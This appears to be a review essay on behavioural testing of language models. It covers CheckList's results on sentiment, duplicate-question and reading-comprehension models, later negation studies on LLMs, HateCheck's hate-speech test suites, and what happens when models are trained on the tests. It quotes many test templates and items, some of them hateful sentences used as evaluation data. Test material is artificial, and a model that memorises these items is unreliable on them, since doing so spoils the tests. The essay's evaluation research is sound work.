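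Other figures in *AutoTestForge* suggest that templates written by language models are about as good as hand-written ones. Before the extra versions were added, sentiment templates from three large models had average failure rates between 12% and 28%, and four of the six results were below the 16.0% for hand-written templates. When hand-written templates went through the whole process, the failure rate was 32.1%, slightly higher than the 31.5% for tests written entirely by language models. Language models saved labour here, but the higher failure rates came mainly from the filtering and the extra versions.

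### Wrong or doubtful labels

A failed case is evidence against a model only if the expected label is right. The label for the airline template is open to dispute, because someone who writes "I didn't love the flight" may have found it acceptable, and then "neutral" would be a fair answer. Ribeiro and colleagues accept two labels in some such cases. SynthEval has only "positive" and "negative", so it counts "This book is not awful" as positive.

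Automatic changes can also alter the right answer. Xing and colleagues admit that swapping related words can turn "delicious food" into "acceptable food". Racharak and colleagues change "common" to "not uncommon" in a question about finding a penguin in Miami, and expect the answer to reverse. But "not uncommon" means fairly common, so a model that correctly gives the same answer to both questions fails the test. Directional tests have a similar problem with sarcasm, since adding "You are brilliant" to the end of a complaint may make it more negative.

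A small share of wrong labels can distort a low failure rate. Suppose a task has two labels, the model is truly wrong on a share f of cases, and a share e of the expected labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

measured failure rate = f(1 − e) + e(1 − f)

With f = 5% and e = 10%, the measured failure rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate. This inflation matters most for strong models, because even a perfect model would appear to fail 10% of the cases.

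### Unnatural sentences

Some templates produce sentences that few people would write, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." *AEON* (2022) warns that test generators cannot guarantee natural sentences, and that poor test cases can cause false alarms. Xing and colleagues rated test cases with a program that judges the quality of web text. The program rated 19% of CheckList's sentiment cases as low quality, compared with 6% of ordinary film-review sentences and under 1% of cases written by Claude 3 Opus. The share for the Claude cases rose to 32% after AutoTestForge added typos and other changes. These ratings are a rough guide, since the program was right about 83% of the time on its own test data.

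An artificial sentence such as "The food is not poor" can still be a fair test, because it is clear and a customer could write it. Extreme changes are harder to defend. Zhao and colleagues added 60 to 70 random characters to toxic sentences, and two toxicity detectors then recognised fewer than 6% of them. With ten random characters, the detectors recognised 84% and 100%. The failure rate in this test therefore depends mostly on how much noise the tester adds.

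### Many cases, little variety

A template can produce thousands of cases that test almost the same thing. If the airline lists 300 nouns for {THING}, it gets 1,200 sentences, but they contain only two negations and two verbs. Yang and colleagues criticise CheckList for tests in which only people's names vary. In one, the model has to judge whether "he would reject her" means the same as "she would reject him" for many different couples. A model that fails one of these cases will probably fail nearly all of them, so a thousand failures provide little more information than ten.

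The word lists also affect the failure rate. If the airline adds "don't" and "do not" to {NEGATION}, and the model handles both, the suite grows to 24 cases but still has 4 failures. The failure rate falls from 33% to 17% although the model has not changed. Reporting results separately for each negation would avoid this.

Averages across capabilities have the same weakness. Bhatt and colleagues weight each capability by its number of test cases. In one annotator's set, about 37,000 of the 83,000 cases covered typos and stray punctuation, while only 1,000 covered requests for dangerous information.

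### Choosing what to test

A suite's results don't cover capabilities that its makers left out, and two careful testers may write very different tests for the same capability. Bhatt and colleagues gave five annotators the same written guidelines and had each write a separate set of templates. The same model's failure rate ranged from 20% to 38% across the five sets, so a failure rate depends partly on who wrote the tests.

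Bhatt and colleagues also asked for templates that produce only offensive sentences, because harmless sentences follow no clear pattern. A detector that flagged every sentence as offensive would therefore pass the suite. HANS avoided this problem by including pairs with both labels, and a CheckList tester can do the same by pairing each negated sentence with a plain one.

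## What CheckList found in models with high benchmark scores

Ribeiro and colleagues' paper introducing CheckList won the award for best overall paper at ACL 2020, a leading conference on language technology. They used CheckList to test models on sentiment analysis, duplicate-question detection and reading comprehension (answering questions from a supplied passage). The models had already scored higher than people on the benchmarks for the last two tasks.

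### Sentiment analysis

The researchers tested three commercial services in November 2019: Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend. They also fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, the film-review dataset, where BERT scored 92.7% and RoBERTa scored 94.8%. The table gives failure rates in percent.

| Example | Expected label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
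|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor. | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | positive or neutral | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | negative | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| I used to hate this airline, although now I like it. | positive | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
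| Do I think this company is bad? No. | positive or neutral | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| A place name changes from Cuba to Canada. | unchanged | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| The company is Australian. | neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| This aircraft is not private. | neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish sentiment tests that models often failed, so these failure rates show specific faults and cannot be averaged into an overall score.

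Several of the results are what a keyword rule would produce. A model that labels a sentence by its strongest word would label one containing "awful" as negative, whatever came after that word. The results on tests with a question and a one-word reply also fit this rule. Microsoft's service failed 9.0% of these tests when the reply was "Yes", where the keyword gives the right answer, but 96.8% when the reply was "No".

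BERT's results on negation show how a benchmark can hide such a fault. About 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain a negation, and BERT got 91.5% of those right, but it failed 74.0% of the sentences like the one about Tuesday. A film review that contains "not" usually has other signs of the writer's opinion, so a model can often label it correctly without identifying what the negation applies to.

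But BERT failed only 13.2% of plain negations such as "The food is not poor", close to its 8.5% error rate on the benchmark's negated sentences. It failed more often when the negation came late in the sentence or was far from the word it negated. It is also odd to call the sentence about Tuesday simple.

The last two rows are of little use for judging BERT and RoBERTa, which had never learned a neutral label. The commercial services had a neutral label and rarely missed a plain neutral statement, but they failed 40% to 74% of cases when the statement contained "not". For these services, the two tests together are good evidence that "not" itself affected the answer.

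BERT and RoBERTa beat the commercial services on almost all the tests that did not require a neutral answer. Ribeiro and colleagues found this surprising, because the companies advertise their services for social media, while BERT and RoBERTa had trained on film reviews. Training without a neutral label may have helped the two research models on some tests. For example, a service failed if it answered "neutral" to "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it", and BERT seldom gave that answer. The missing label cannot explain the results for negation at the end of a sentence, where "neutral" counted as correct.

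Models also failed tests unrelated to grammar. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" to a tweet raised Google's score for positive sentiment by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. Adding a random web address or user name changed 24.8% of Amazon's answers.

All three commercial services passed a fairness test made of sentences like "I am a black woman", which they always labelled neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this shows only that the services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". A service that passes could still rate complaints in one dialect as angrier than the same complaints in another. BERT always answered "negative" when the sentence contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and "positive" for "Asian" or "straight". BERT had no neutral label, so it had to give one of these two answers, but that doesn't explain why its answer depended on the group.

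### Duplicate questions

BERT scored 91.1% and RoBERTa 91.3% on Quora Question Pairs, a benchmark of questions from the website Quora, but their failure rates on CheckList's tests often differed widely.

| Question pair | Correct answer | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm? | different | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| What was Danielle Bennett's life before becoming an agent? / The same with "after" | different | 100% | 0% |
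| How can I become more optimistic? / How can I become less pessimistic? | duplicate | 69.4% | 100% |
| Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | duplicate | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| Does Danielle support Alyssa? / Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | different | 97.4% | 100% |
| Would he reject her? / Would she reject him? (shortened) | different | 79.0% | 96.6% |

A developer comparing the two models by accuracy would see a difference of only 0.2 points, but on the test in the second row, BERT fails every case and RoBERTa fails none. These figures come from one version of each model, and McCoy and colleagues found with a hundred copies of BERT that such results can vary a lot between training runs. The figures therefore don't establish that RoBERTa is generally better with "before" and "after".

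RoBERTa's errors with passive sentences would fit a rule based on the order of the names. It wrongly answered "different" for the pair about Anna and Benjamin, where the order changes, and "duplicate" for the pair about Danielle and Alyssa, where it stays the same. But the rule fails for questions such as "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which RoBERTa labelled as duplicates every time although the order of the names changes. RoBERTa also failed every case in which swapping the names keeps the meaning, such as "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", which it labelled as different. Guessing cannot produce failure rates this high, so RoBERTa was relying on some regularity, but its outputs are not enough to identify it.

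The models also made errors with names. Changing Donald Trump to John Green in only one of two duplicate questions should make them different, but BERT still called them duplicates in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%. In another test, the researchers kept a question's first word and names and used a program to replace the other words. The models still called about three in ten of the resulting pairs duplicates. Ribeiro and colleagues infer that the models relied too heavily on shared names.

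This inference is reasonable, but the 91% accuracy was a valid measure of performance on questions people had asked on Quora, few of which differ only in who is hurting whom. The tests show that the score does not support the broader claim that the models could recognise when two questions mean the same thing.

### Reading comprehension

The third model was the large version of BERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. It scored 93.2 on F1, which here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of an accepted answer. But it failed many of CheckList's questions about passages of one or two sentences.

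| Passage and question | Correct answer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria is younger than Dylan. Who is less young? | Dylan | 20.0% |
| Richard bothers Elizabeth. Who is bothered? | Elizabeth | 60.8% |
| Logan became a farmer before Danielle did. Who became a farmer last? | Danielle | 82.9% |
| Anna is worried about the project. Matthew is extremely worried about the project. Who is least worried? | Anna | 91.3% |
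| Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor? | Aaron | 100% |
| Melissa and Antonio are friends. He is a journalist, and she is an adviser. Who is a journalist? | Antonio | 100% |

A wrong answer did not always mean that the model had misunderstood the passage. One passage says that Jason and Abigail were both journalists and that Abigail is now a model. When asked who is a model, BERT copied out a long stretch of the passage that began and ended with "Abigail". The test counted this as wrong, though BERT may only have misjudged where the answer ended.

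The most revealing result came from a template about professions that was filled in with men's and women's names, represented here by John and Mary.

| Passage | Correct answer to "Who is a doctor?" or "Who is a secretary?" | BERT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| John is not a doctor, Mary is. | Mary | 89.1% |
| Mary is not a doctor, John is. | John | 3.2% |
| John is not a secretary, Mary is. | Mary | 4.0% |
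| Mary is not a secretary, John is. | John | 60.5% |

The grammar is the same in every row, so a model that understood the negation would do about equally well on all four. A model that ignored it and always chose the man as doctor and the woman as secretary would fail the first and last rows completely and get the other two right. BERT came close to this pattern. Its 96.8% accuracy on the second row is poor evidence that it could handle negation, because following the stereotype gives the same answer.

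### Can other people find faults with it?

Ribeiro and colleagues knew what they were looking for, so they also ran two studies with other testers. In the first, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service spent about five hours using CheckList on its own model. The team already ran public benchmarks and benchmarks it had built for problems such as negation and emojis, and it added examples whenever a customer reported a fault.

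The researchers didn't show the team their own tests. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to implement roughly 20. Some covered behaviour the researchers had not considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou", implied negation ("I wish it was good"), and complaints that depend on what a customer expects ("There was no AC"). The team reported finding many new bugs and said it would make CheckList part of its development process.

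This was a demanding setting because the easy faults should already have been fixed. But there was no comparison group, so five hours of concentrated testing by any method might have found some of the same bugs. The paper also does not say how many bugs were found. The first author worked at Microsoft, and the researchers helped write the tests.

In the second study, eighteen people with at least intermediate experience in language technology, eight from industry and ten from universities, each spent two hours testing BERT on detecting duplicate questions. A comparison group of six had no help, another group had the list of capabilities, and the third had the list, the templates and the word suggestions. All three groups wrote only tests with known answers. Each participant rated the failures in each test from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use), and the researchers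 counted a rating of 3 or more as a significant bug.

| Average per person | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Significant bugs | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |

The paper's main finding is that people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. Most of that gain came from the list of capabilities, which is easy to share. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the gap of 3.3 bugs between the first two groups is about four times its standard error, which is convincing even with six people in each group. The further gain of 0.7 from the templates is smaller than its standard error, so the study doesn't show whether they helped people find more bugs, though they clearly helped people write more test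 cases.

Self-rated severity is a weak measure because participants may overrate faults they have just discovered. The researchers therefore had someone who had written no tests rate the bugs again, and the totals were nearly identical, which supports the original ratings. However, the study counts each highly rated test as a bug, so two such tests for the same weakness count as two bugs. People with the list wrote almost twice as many tests, which explains part of their lead. The rest came from a higher proportion of their tests exposing a significant bug, 54% compared with 38% for people without help.

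### CheckList's suites on GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5

The models that failed these tests are now old, and no later study described here repeats the tests one by one on a model from 2026. The evidence about newer models comes from average scores on the original suites and from similar tests with different sentences.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, ran all three suites on GPT-3.5, on Zephyr (a chat model with 7 billion parameters), and on five sizes of Google's Flan-T5. For each task they combined the benchmark score, d, and the average pass rate over the suite's tests, s, in a single number:

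G = 2ds / (d + s)

Since d is at most 1, s is at least G / (2 − G). GPT-3.5 had a G of 0.931 for sentiment, so its average pass rate was at least 87%. The same calculation gives at least 78% on duplicate questions for the version of Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters, and at least 83% on reading comprehension when its prompt included worked examples. By 2023 the best models passed most of the tests, although a model with a high average can still fail a few tests completely.

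GPT-3.5 did much worse on reading comprehension, with a G of 0.144 without worked examples and 0.642 with them. The benchmark half of that score required an exact match with the accepted answer, so a chatbot got no credit for a correct answer given in a full sentence. The 0.144 probably reflects the format of the answers more than comprehension.

The researchers also gave the models an instruction for every test in a suite, such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer". Averaged over all the models, the instructions helped most with conventions, such as when to call a sentence neutral. The five tests they harmed most were about negation, antonyms and pronouns. A rule can clarify what a tester wants but does not supply a missing skill, and dozens of rules at once gave the models more to misapply.

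Luz de Araujo and Roth quote model answers that repeat some of BERT's mistakes. One model treated "Does Samuel follow Jamie?" and "Is Samuel followed by Jamie?" as the same question. When told that Taylor was pessimistic about a project and Kevin was mildly pessimistic, it named Taylor as the least pessimistic. Its prompt included the full list of rules and an instruction to explain which ones applied. Prompts of this kind generally made the models less accurate.

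### Similar tests on GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini

Racharak and colleagues changed 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions in ways modelled on CheckList. The table shows how often GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to the original and changed versions broke the expected relation when the prompt had no worked examples.

| Change to the question | GPT-4o, question only | GPT-4o, with background facts | Gemini, question only | Gemini, with background facts |
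|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 24% | 6% | 26% | 8% |
| Swapped letters | 14% | 6% | 28% | 8% |
| Same meaning, new structure | 14% | 4% | 18% | 8% |
| Added pronoun | 16% | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Negation | 34% | 16% | 40% | 36% |

Most of the failures disappeared when the prompt supplied the relevant facts. In many of these cases, the model probably didn't know the answer, so a small change in wording was enough to change its response. Negation is the exception, especially for Gemini. But some of the negated questions have the wrong expected answer, such as the one about a "not uncommon" penguin in Miami, and with only 50 questions, each failure adds two percentage points to the failure rate.

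On the chat messages, GPT-4o failed 16% of the cases with swapped letters, while BERT had failed 5.2% of CheckList's typo cases. These rates don't show that GPT-4o copes worse with typos, because Racharak and colleagues counted every changed label, while CheckList ignores a changed label if the probability moves by 0.1 or less. BERT also had only two labels to switch between.

Some of their examples are real faults. Gemini changed its answer about an applicant with multiple sclerosis when "sclerosis" was misspelled as "scleorsis". Other examples are doubtful. GPT-4o answered that a Boeing 737 could hold all the Chief Justices the United States has had, but not all the female ones. The researchers treat this as possible gender bias, but there had never been a female Chief Justice, so the changed question rests on a false assumption.

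Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations of this kind from earlier papers and ran 36 of them on four tasks, for about 560,000 tests. GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests, Llama 3.1 70B failed 18%, and Hermes 2, a smaller open model, failed 21%.

The researchers then examined 967 of the failures by hand and judged 62% of them genuine. In one false alarm, the program that added typos had turned "capital" into "apitpul", which many people wouldn't recognise either. In others, the model had given a different but correct answer, such as calling Charles II the "successor" of Charles I instead of his "son". If the sample is typical, the true average failure rate is about 11%, not 18%.

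Changing a sentence from active to passive, or back, led to failures in 15% of cases. BERT and RoBERTa failed far more often on CheckList's passive questions, though the tasks are different. Adding a negation led to failures in 27% of cases, though a second breakdown in the same study implies 37%.

The models did worst when roles were reversed. If Charles II is the son of Charles I, swapping the names should turn "son" into "father". The models failed 80% of these tests, and Cho and colleagues list role reversal among the relations that produced few false alarms. But in more than four-fifths of the cases, the model's first answer had not matched the dataset's label either, so the failure rate reflects difficulty with the task as a whole as well as with roles.

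Finding a fault in a large language model is also less useful than finding one in ordinary software. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same group, points out that a failed software test leads a programmer to a particular piece of code. A developer can't trace a language model's fault in this way, because the cause may be spread across billions of parameters, but can still change the prompt or filter the outputs.

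### Negation in 2026

Of the older failures, negation has the most recent evidence. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built about 105,000 pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a good answer to the second. Among cases where the model answered the first question correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the second.

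GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Both models are recent, but neither is its company's strongest. Some of the questions resemble "Who is not an actor?", the CheckList test that BERT failed every time. For example, the models read documents about an invented family and had to say who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the father-in-law's name in 61% of questions like this and Claude Sonnet 5 in 33%.

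Yoon and colleagues found that, in the six open models they tested, the more confident a model was in the original answer, the more often it repeated it. Greater confidence should help a model that understands these questions, because it would use the original answer to decide what to rule out. When they examined the internal workings of four of the models, they found that the negation weakened the original answer and strengthened a favoured alternative, such as Paris for capital cities. If the original answer started out strong enough, the model still gave it.

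The questions are strange, though. Someone asked "What is never the capital of India?" might assume a slip and answer "New Delhi", and a model trained to be helpful might do the same. The researchers filtered the questions with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models under test, but told it to judge grammar and meaning, not naturalness. Part of the failure rate may therefore reflect how a model interprets an odd question rather than whether it can process negation. Size alone also does not explain the differences between models, since the open model Gemma 3 27B repeated its answer less often than either commercial model.

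Other work is harder to explain this way. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models' accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix, such as "un-", or with the word "not". The content was identical, so a model that worked from the meaning should have done equally well on both. The paper also cites Elkins and Chun's audit of how models handle negation in ethical decisions, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the wording contained a simple negation and 100% of the time when it contained a compound one.

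## HateCheck and the effect of training on the tests

CheckList covers abilities that matter for many uses of a language model, but a tester can also build a suite for one use. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests the software that social media companies use to find hate speech, which the paper defines as abuse aimed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to one. This software leaves the targets of hate speech unprotected when it misses abuse, and it can also silence them by flagging too much, because they often quote the abuse or reuse its words.

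### Choosing and checking the tests

The researchers interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and asked what moderation systems get wrong. Several said that the systems flag counter-speech, in which someone quotes a hateful post to condemn it.

The interviews and a review of earlier research produced 59 candidate behaviours, and the researchers kept 29. They dropped those that need images, other languages or a surrounding conversation, and those where people disagree about the right label, such as humour. Dropping them makes a failure easy to interpret, but it leaves out some of the hardest decisions a moderator faces.

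Eighteen of HateCheck's 29 tests contain hate and 11 contain acceptable text. Most cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators labelled each of the original 3,901 cases, and at least four agreed with the intended label on all but 22. The researchers removed those 22 and all other cases made from the same templates, so that each group would still appear equally often. That left 3,728 cases, 2,563 of them hateful.

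### Similar words with opposite labels

The acceptable cases are slightly altered versions of hateful ones. "I love immigrants" contrasts with "I hate immigrants", and "No Muslim deserves to die" contains the words of a threat but rejects it. Other contrasts are counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. A detector that reacts only to alarming words will get these wrong.

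Röttger and colleagues tested two copies of BERT, each fine-tuned on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial services (Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja). The table gives the percentage of cases each got right.

| Test | Correct label | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate using a slur | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
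| Reclaimed slur | acceptable | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hate using profanity | hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100 | 1.4 |
| Profanity without hate | acceptable | 99.0 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Negated hate | acceptable | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | acceptable | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| *All hateful cases* | | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| *All acceptable cases* | | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
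| *All cases* | | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

Perspective's total of 76.6% is only 7.8 points above the 68.8% that a program would score by calling every case hateful. Both copies of BERT scored below 68.8%. Perspective also flagged 96% of the sentences that reject hate, which the total doesn't show.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely partly on keywords. They count the profanity results as an exception, because three of the detectors seemed to tell hateful swearing from harmless swearing. A simpler explanation is that the detectors flag hostile language whenever a protected group is named. This rule would get both kinds of swearing right, because the hateful cases name a group and the harmless ones are complaints about things like a bad day. It would fail on negated hate and counter-speech, as Perspective did. It would also leave "I really can't stand cauliflower" unflagged,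 and Perspective was right on 95% of cases like that. But the rule doesn't fully explain the results, since Perspective also flagged nearly half of the positive statements about groups.

The two copies of BERT behaved very differently, although both had a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on ordinary held-out data. On sentences that were identical except for the group named, the copy trained on the Davidson tweets was right 35% of the time for women and about 70% of the time for every other group. The copy trained on the Founta tweets did worst on sentences about disabled people, getting 37% right.

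### Ten more languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 cases in all. Native speakers adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally. The target groups vary by language, and the Hindi suite, for example, includes lower-caste people. The suite omits reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent for them.

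The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual model, XLM-T, on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. Its macro-F1 was 0.85 on held-out Spanish tweets but 0.70 on the Spanish test suite. Accuracy on negated hate ranged from 10% in Hindi to 44% in Mandarin. The model got 35% of these cases right in Spanish, a language it had trained on, so unfamiliar languages were only part of the problem.

### Large language models as moderators

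Platforms are now turning to large language models, whose prompts can include a moderation policy. But small open models have recently done badly on HateCheck's contrasts. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 misclassified 94% of counter-speech quoting hate and 71% of reclaimed slurs, averaged over several definitions of hate speech.

The best current models do far better. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested two from OpenAI on HateCheck and three other datasets, and report these macro-F1 scores:

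| | HateCheck | Texts written to fool detectors | Social media comments (MHS) | Social media posts (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.776 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 | 0.858 | 0.691 | 0.677 |

Perspective's accuracy in 2020 works out to about 0.70 on the same measure. The new models have therefore closed most of the gap on HateCheck, though they are much weaker on real posts. Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts in HateXplain, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful.

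HateCheck excludes cases with debatable labels, which are common among real posts. The prompt also included HateCheck's definition of hate, under which counter-speech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs are acceptable, so it gave the models the rule for the hardest tests. The definition may not have mattered much, because omitting it changed the score of Jev, a cheaper model in the same study, by at most half a point. HateCheck has also been public since 2020, and Paschalides and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the models were trained on it.

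A detector could have a total this high and still fail every test of one kind. HateCheck has only 81 cases of reclaimed slurs, and a detector that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have a macro-F1 of 0.974, the same as Luna's. Luna may well handle reclaimed slurs, but we cannot tell from its total.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, looked at reclaimed slurs separately, using 300 social media posts that members of the affected communities had labelled. Their eight systems, built on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, agreed with the community labels little better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, and only two systems were more accurate than always answering "reclaimed", both with definitions added to the prompt.

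One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers designed it to screen chatbot conversations, not social media posts. The annotators also assumed, when judging each post, that its writer belonged to the group, which a moderator often cannot tell from the text.

Hate is also much rarer on a platform than in HateCheck. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 240,000 tweets from a single day and had annotators label them. They scored detectors by average precision, which is high when a detector ranks hateful texts above the rest. The average score was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the day's tweets.

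Much of that gap comes from the difference in how common hateful texts are. About 69% of HateCheck is hateful, compared with only 0.7% of the tweets, and ranking texts at random would give an average precision close to those shares. If a detector caught 90% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, 98% of its flags on HateCheck would be correct. Among 10,000 tweets, 70 of them hateful, it would flag 63 hateful tweets and about 497 others, so only 11% of its flags would be correct.

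The detectors also confused hate with ordinary rudeness. Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group made up 32% of the 50 tweets they ranked most hateful in each sample. HateCheck has only 192 cases of abuse aimed at objects, individuals or unprotected groups such as artists. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which included GPT-5.1, found that fully automated moderation would either remove much acceptable content or miss a substantial share of the hate. A platform therefore needs to test a detector on a sample of its own posts as well as on HateCheck.

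### Training on HateCheck

If a detector fails on counter-speech, Röttger and colleagues suggest training it on more counter-speech, but they warn that the extra data may bring biases of its own. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes a detector trained on several rounds of text that people wrote to fool earlier versions. Its accuracy on HateCheck was 60% in the first round. In the last round, it was 95% on hateful cases and 93% on acceptable ones. But the paper cautions that HateCheck may not be a truly independent check, because the training texts exploit many of the same weaknesses.

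In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) measured what a model learns from training on the test suite. They fine-tuned BERT on hateful and ordinary tweets, then on part of HateCheck, and withheld different parts for testing.

| Withheld from training | Effect on the withheld cases |
|---|---|
| A random share of the cases in every test | Large gain |
| All cases about one group, such as Muslims | Gain |
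| One whole test, such as negated hate | Smaller gain |
| A whole class, such as both negation tests | No significant change |

BERT generalised most easily to new groups, which is unsurprising because the same templates serve all seven groups. It could also handle a withheld test if it had trained on a related one, but this benefit disappeared when the researchers withheld the whole class of related tests. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used half of the withheld cases to choose the training settings.

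Training BERT on HateCheck significantly reduced its performance on ordinary tweets. In one tweet, someone asking for a scholarship had put spaces between the letters of the first few words. BERT gave a 98% probability that this tweet was acceptable before the training and 1% afterwards. HateCheck was designed to expose shortcuts, but all 760 of its cases with misspellings, missing spaces or added spaces are hateful. It includes acceptable contrasts for slurs and negation but not for odd spelling, so BERT could learn a new shortcut of treating odd spelling as a sign of hate.

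### Passing the tests and failing the task

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, ran similar experiments with CheckList's three suites. They compared BERT trained on the ordinary dataset alone, BERT trained on the dataset and then on the suite, and BERT trained on a mixture of the two. These are its scores on ordinary test questions:

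| Ordinary test | Dataset only | Dataset, then suite | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.7% | 82.3% | 91.3% |
| Duplicate questions (Quora) | 91.3% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD, exact match) | 84.6% | 3.8% | 85.5% |

The reading model whose score fell to 3.8% still passed roughly 90% of the suite's tests. The researchers found that some models that had failed in this way answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. Such an answer passes an invariance test because it stays the same when the tester adds a typo to the question. The models gave proper answers on tests with known answers, so they had learned to treat those tests differently from invariance tests.

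A sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests behaved just as strangely. It classified 95% of film reviews as negative, but did so for almost none of the suite's sentences with known labels.

Mixing in ordinary data prevented the collapse, but did not make the models good at behaviours they had not trained on. Working back from G, the combined score that the researchers also used for GPT-3.5, gives these average pass rates for the mixture:

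| Suite | No training on the suite | All tests in training | Each test withheld in turn | Each class withheld in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 61% | 97% | 91% | 71% |
| Duplicate questions | 63% | 96% | 68% | 60% |
| Reading comprehension | 56% | 98% | 54% | 52% |

After training on the suite, the sentiment model did a good deal better on new kinds of test, but the reading model did not. A developer who looked only at the third column would think that all three models had nearly mastered their tasks.

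### Repairing a model without spoiling the test

Developers who ignore a published suite miss the chance to fix the faults it exposes, but if they train on similar sentences, a pass may show only that the model has learned the templates.

Withholding some tests gives a more realistic estimate, but it can still be too high or too low. It is too high when the withheld test resembles one the model trained on, and no withheld test can represent a fault that the suite's makers never thought of. The estimate can be too low when training on one pattern makes the model worse at a withheld one. For example, "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same with the names swapped, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not. A model trained on only one of these patterns tends to apply its label to the other, and can do worse than a model trained on neither.

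Luz de Araujo and Roth also tried seven techniques meant to help models generalise, including stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. None was consistently the best, and none significantly improved reading comprehension when a whole class was withheld. They advise against training on behavioural tests for now.

Luz de Araujo and Roth later avoided training altogether by putting an instruction for each test in the prompt. They used four test suites, including HateCheck, and measured how far the benefits spread by leaving out the instruction that applied to the case being tested. Models with more than about three billion parameters could benefit, sometimes even on behaviours whose instructions were missing, and they found overfitting to be much less of a problem than with fine-tuning. But written rules are not a reliable fix either. When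 Paschalides and colleagues gave models each dataset's own definition of hate speech, agreement with the labels significantly improved in 8 of 28 comparisons and significantly worsened in another 8.

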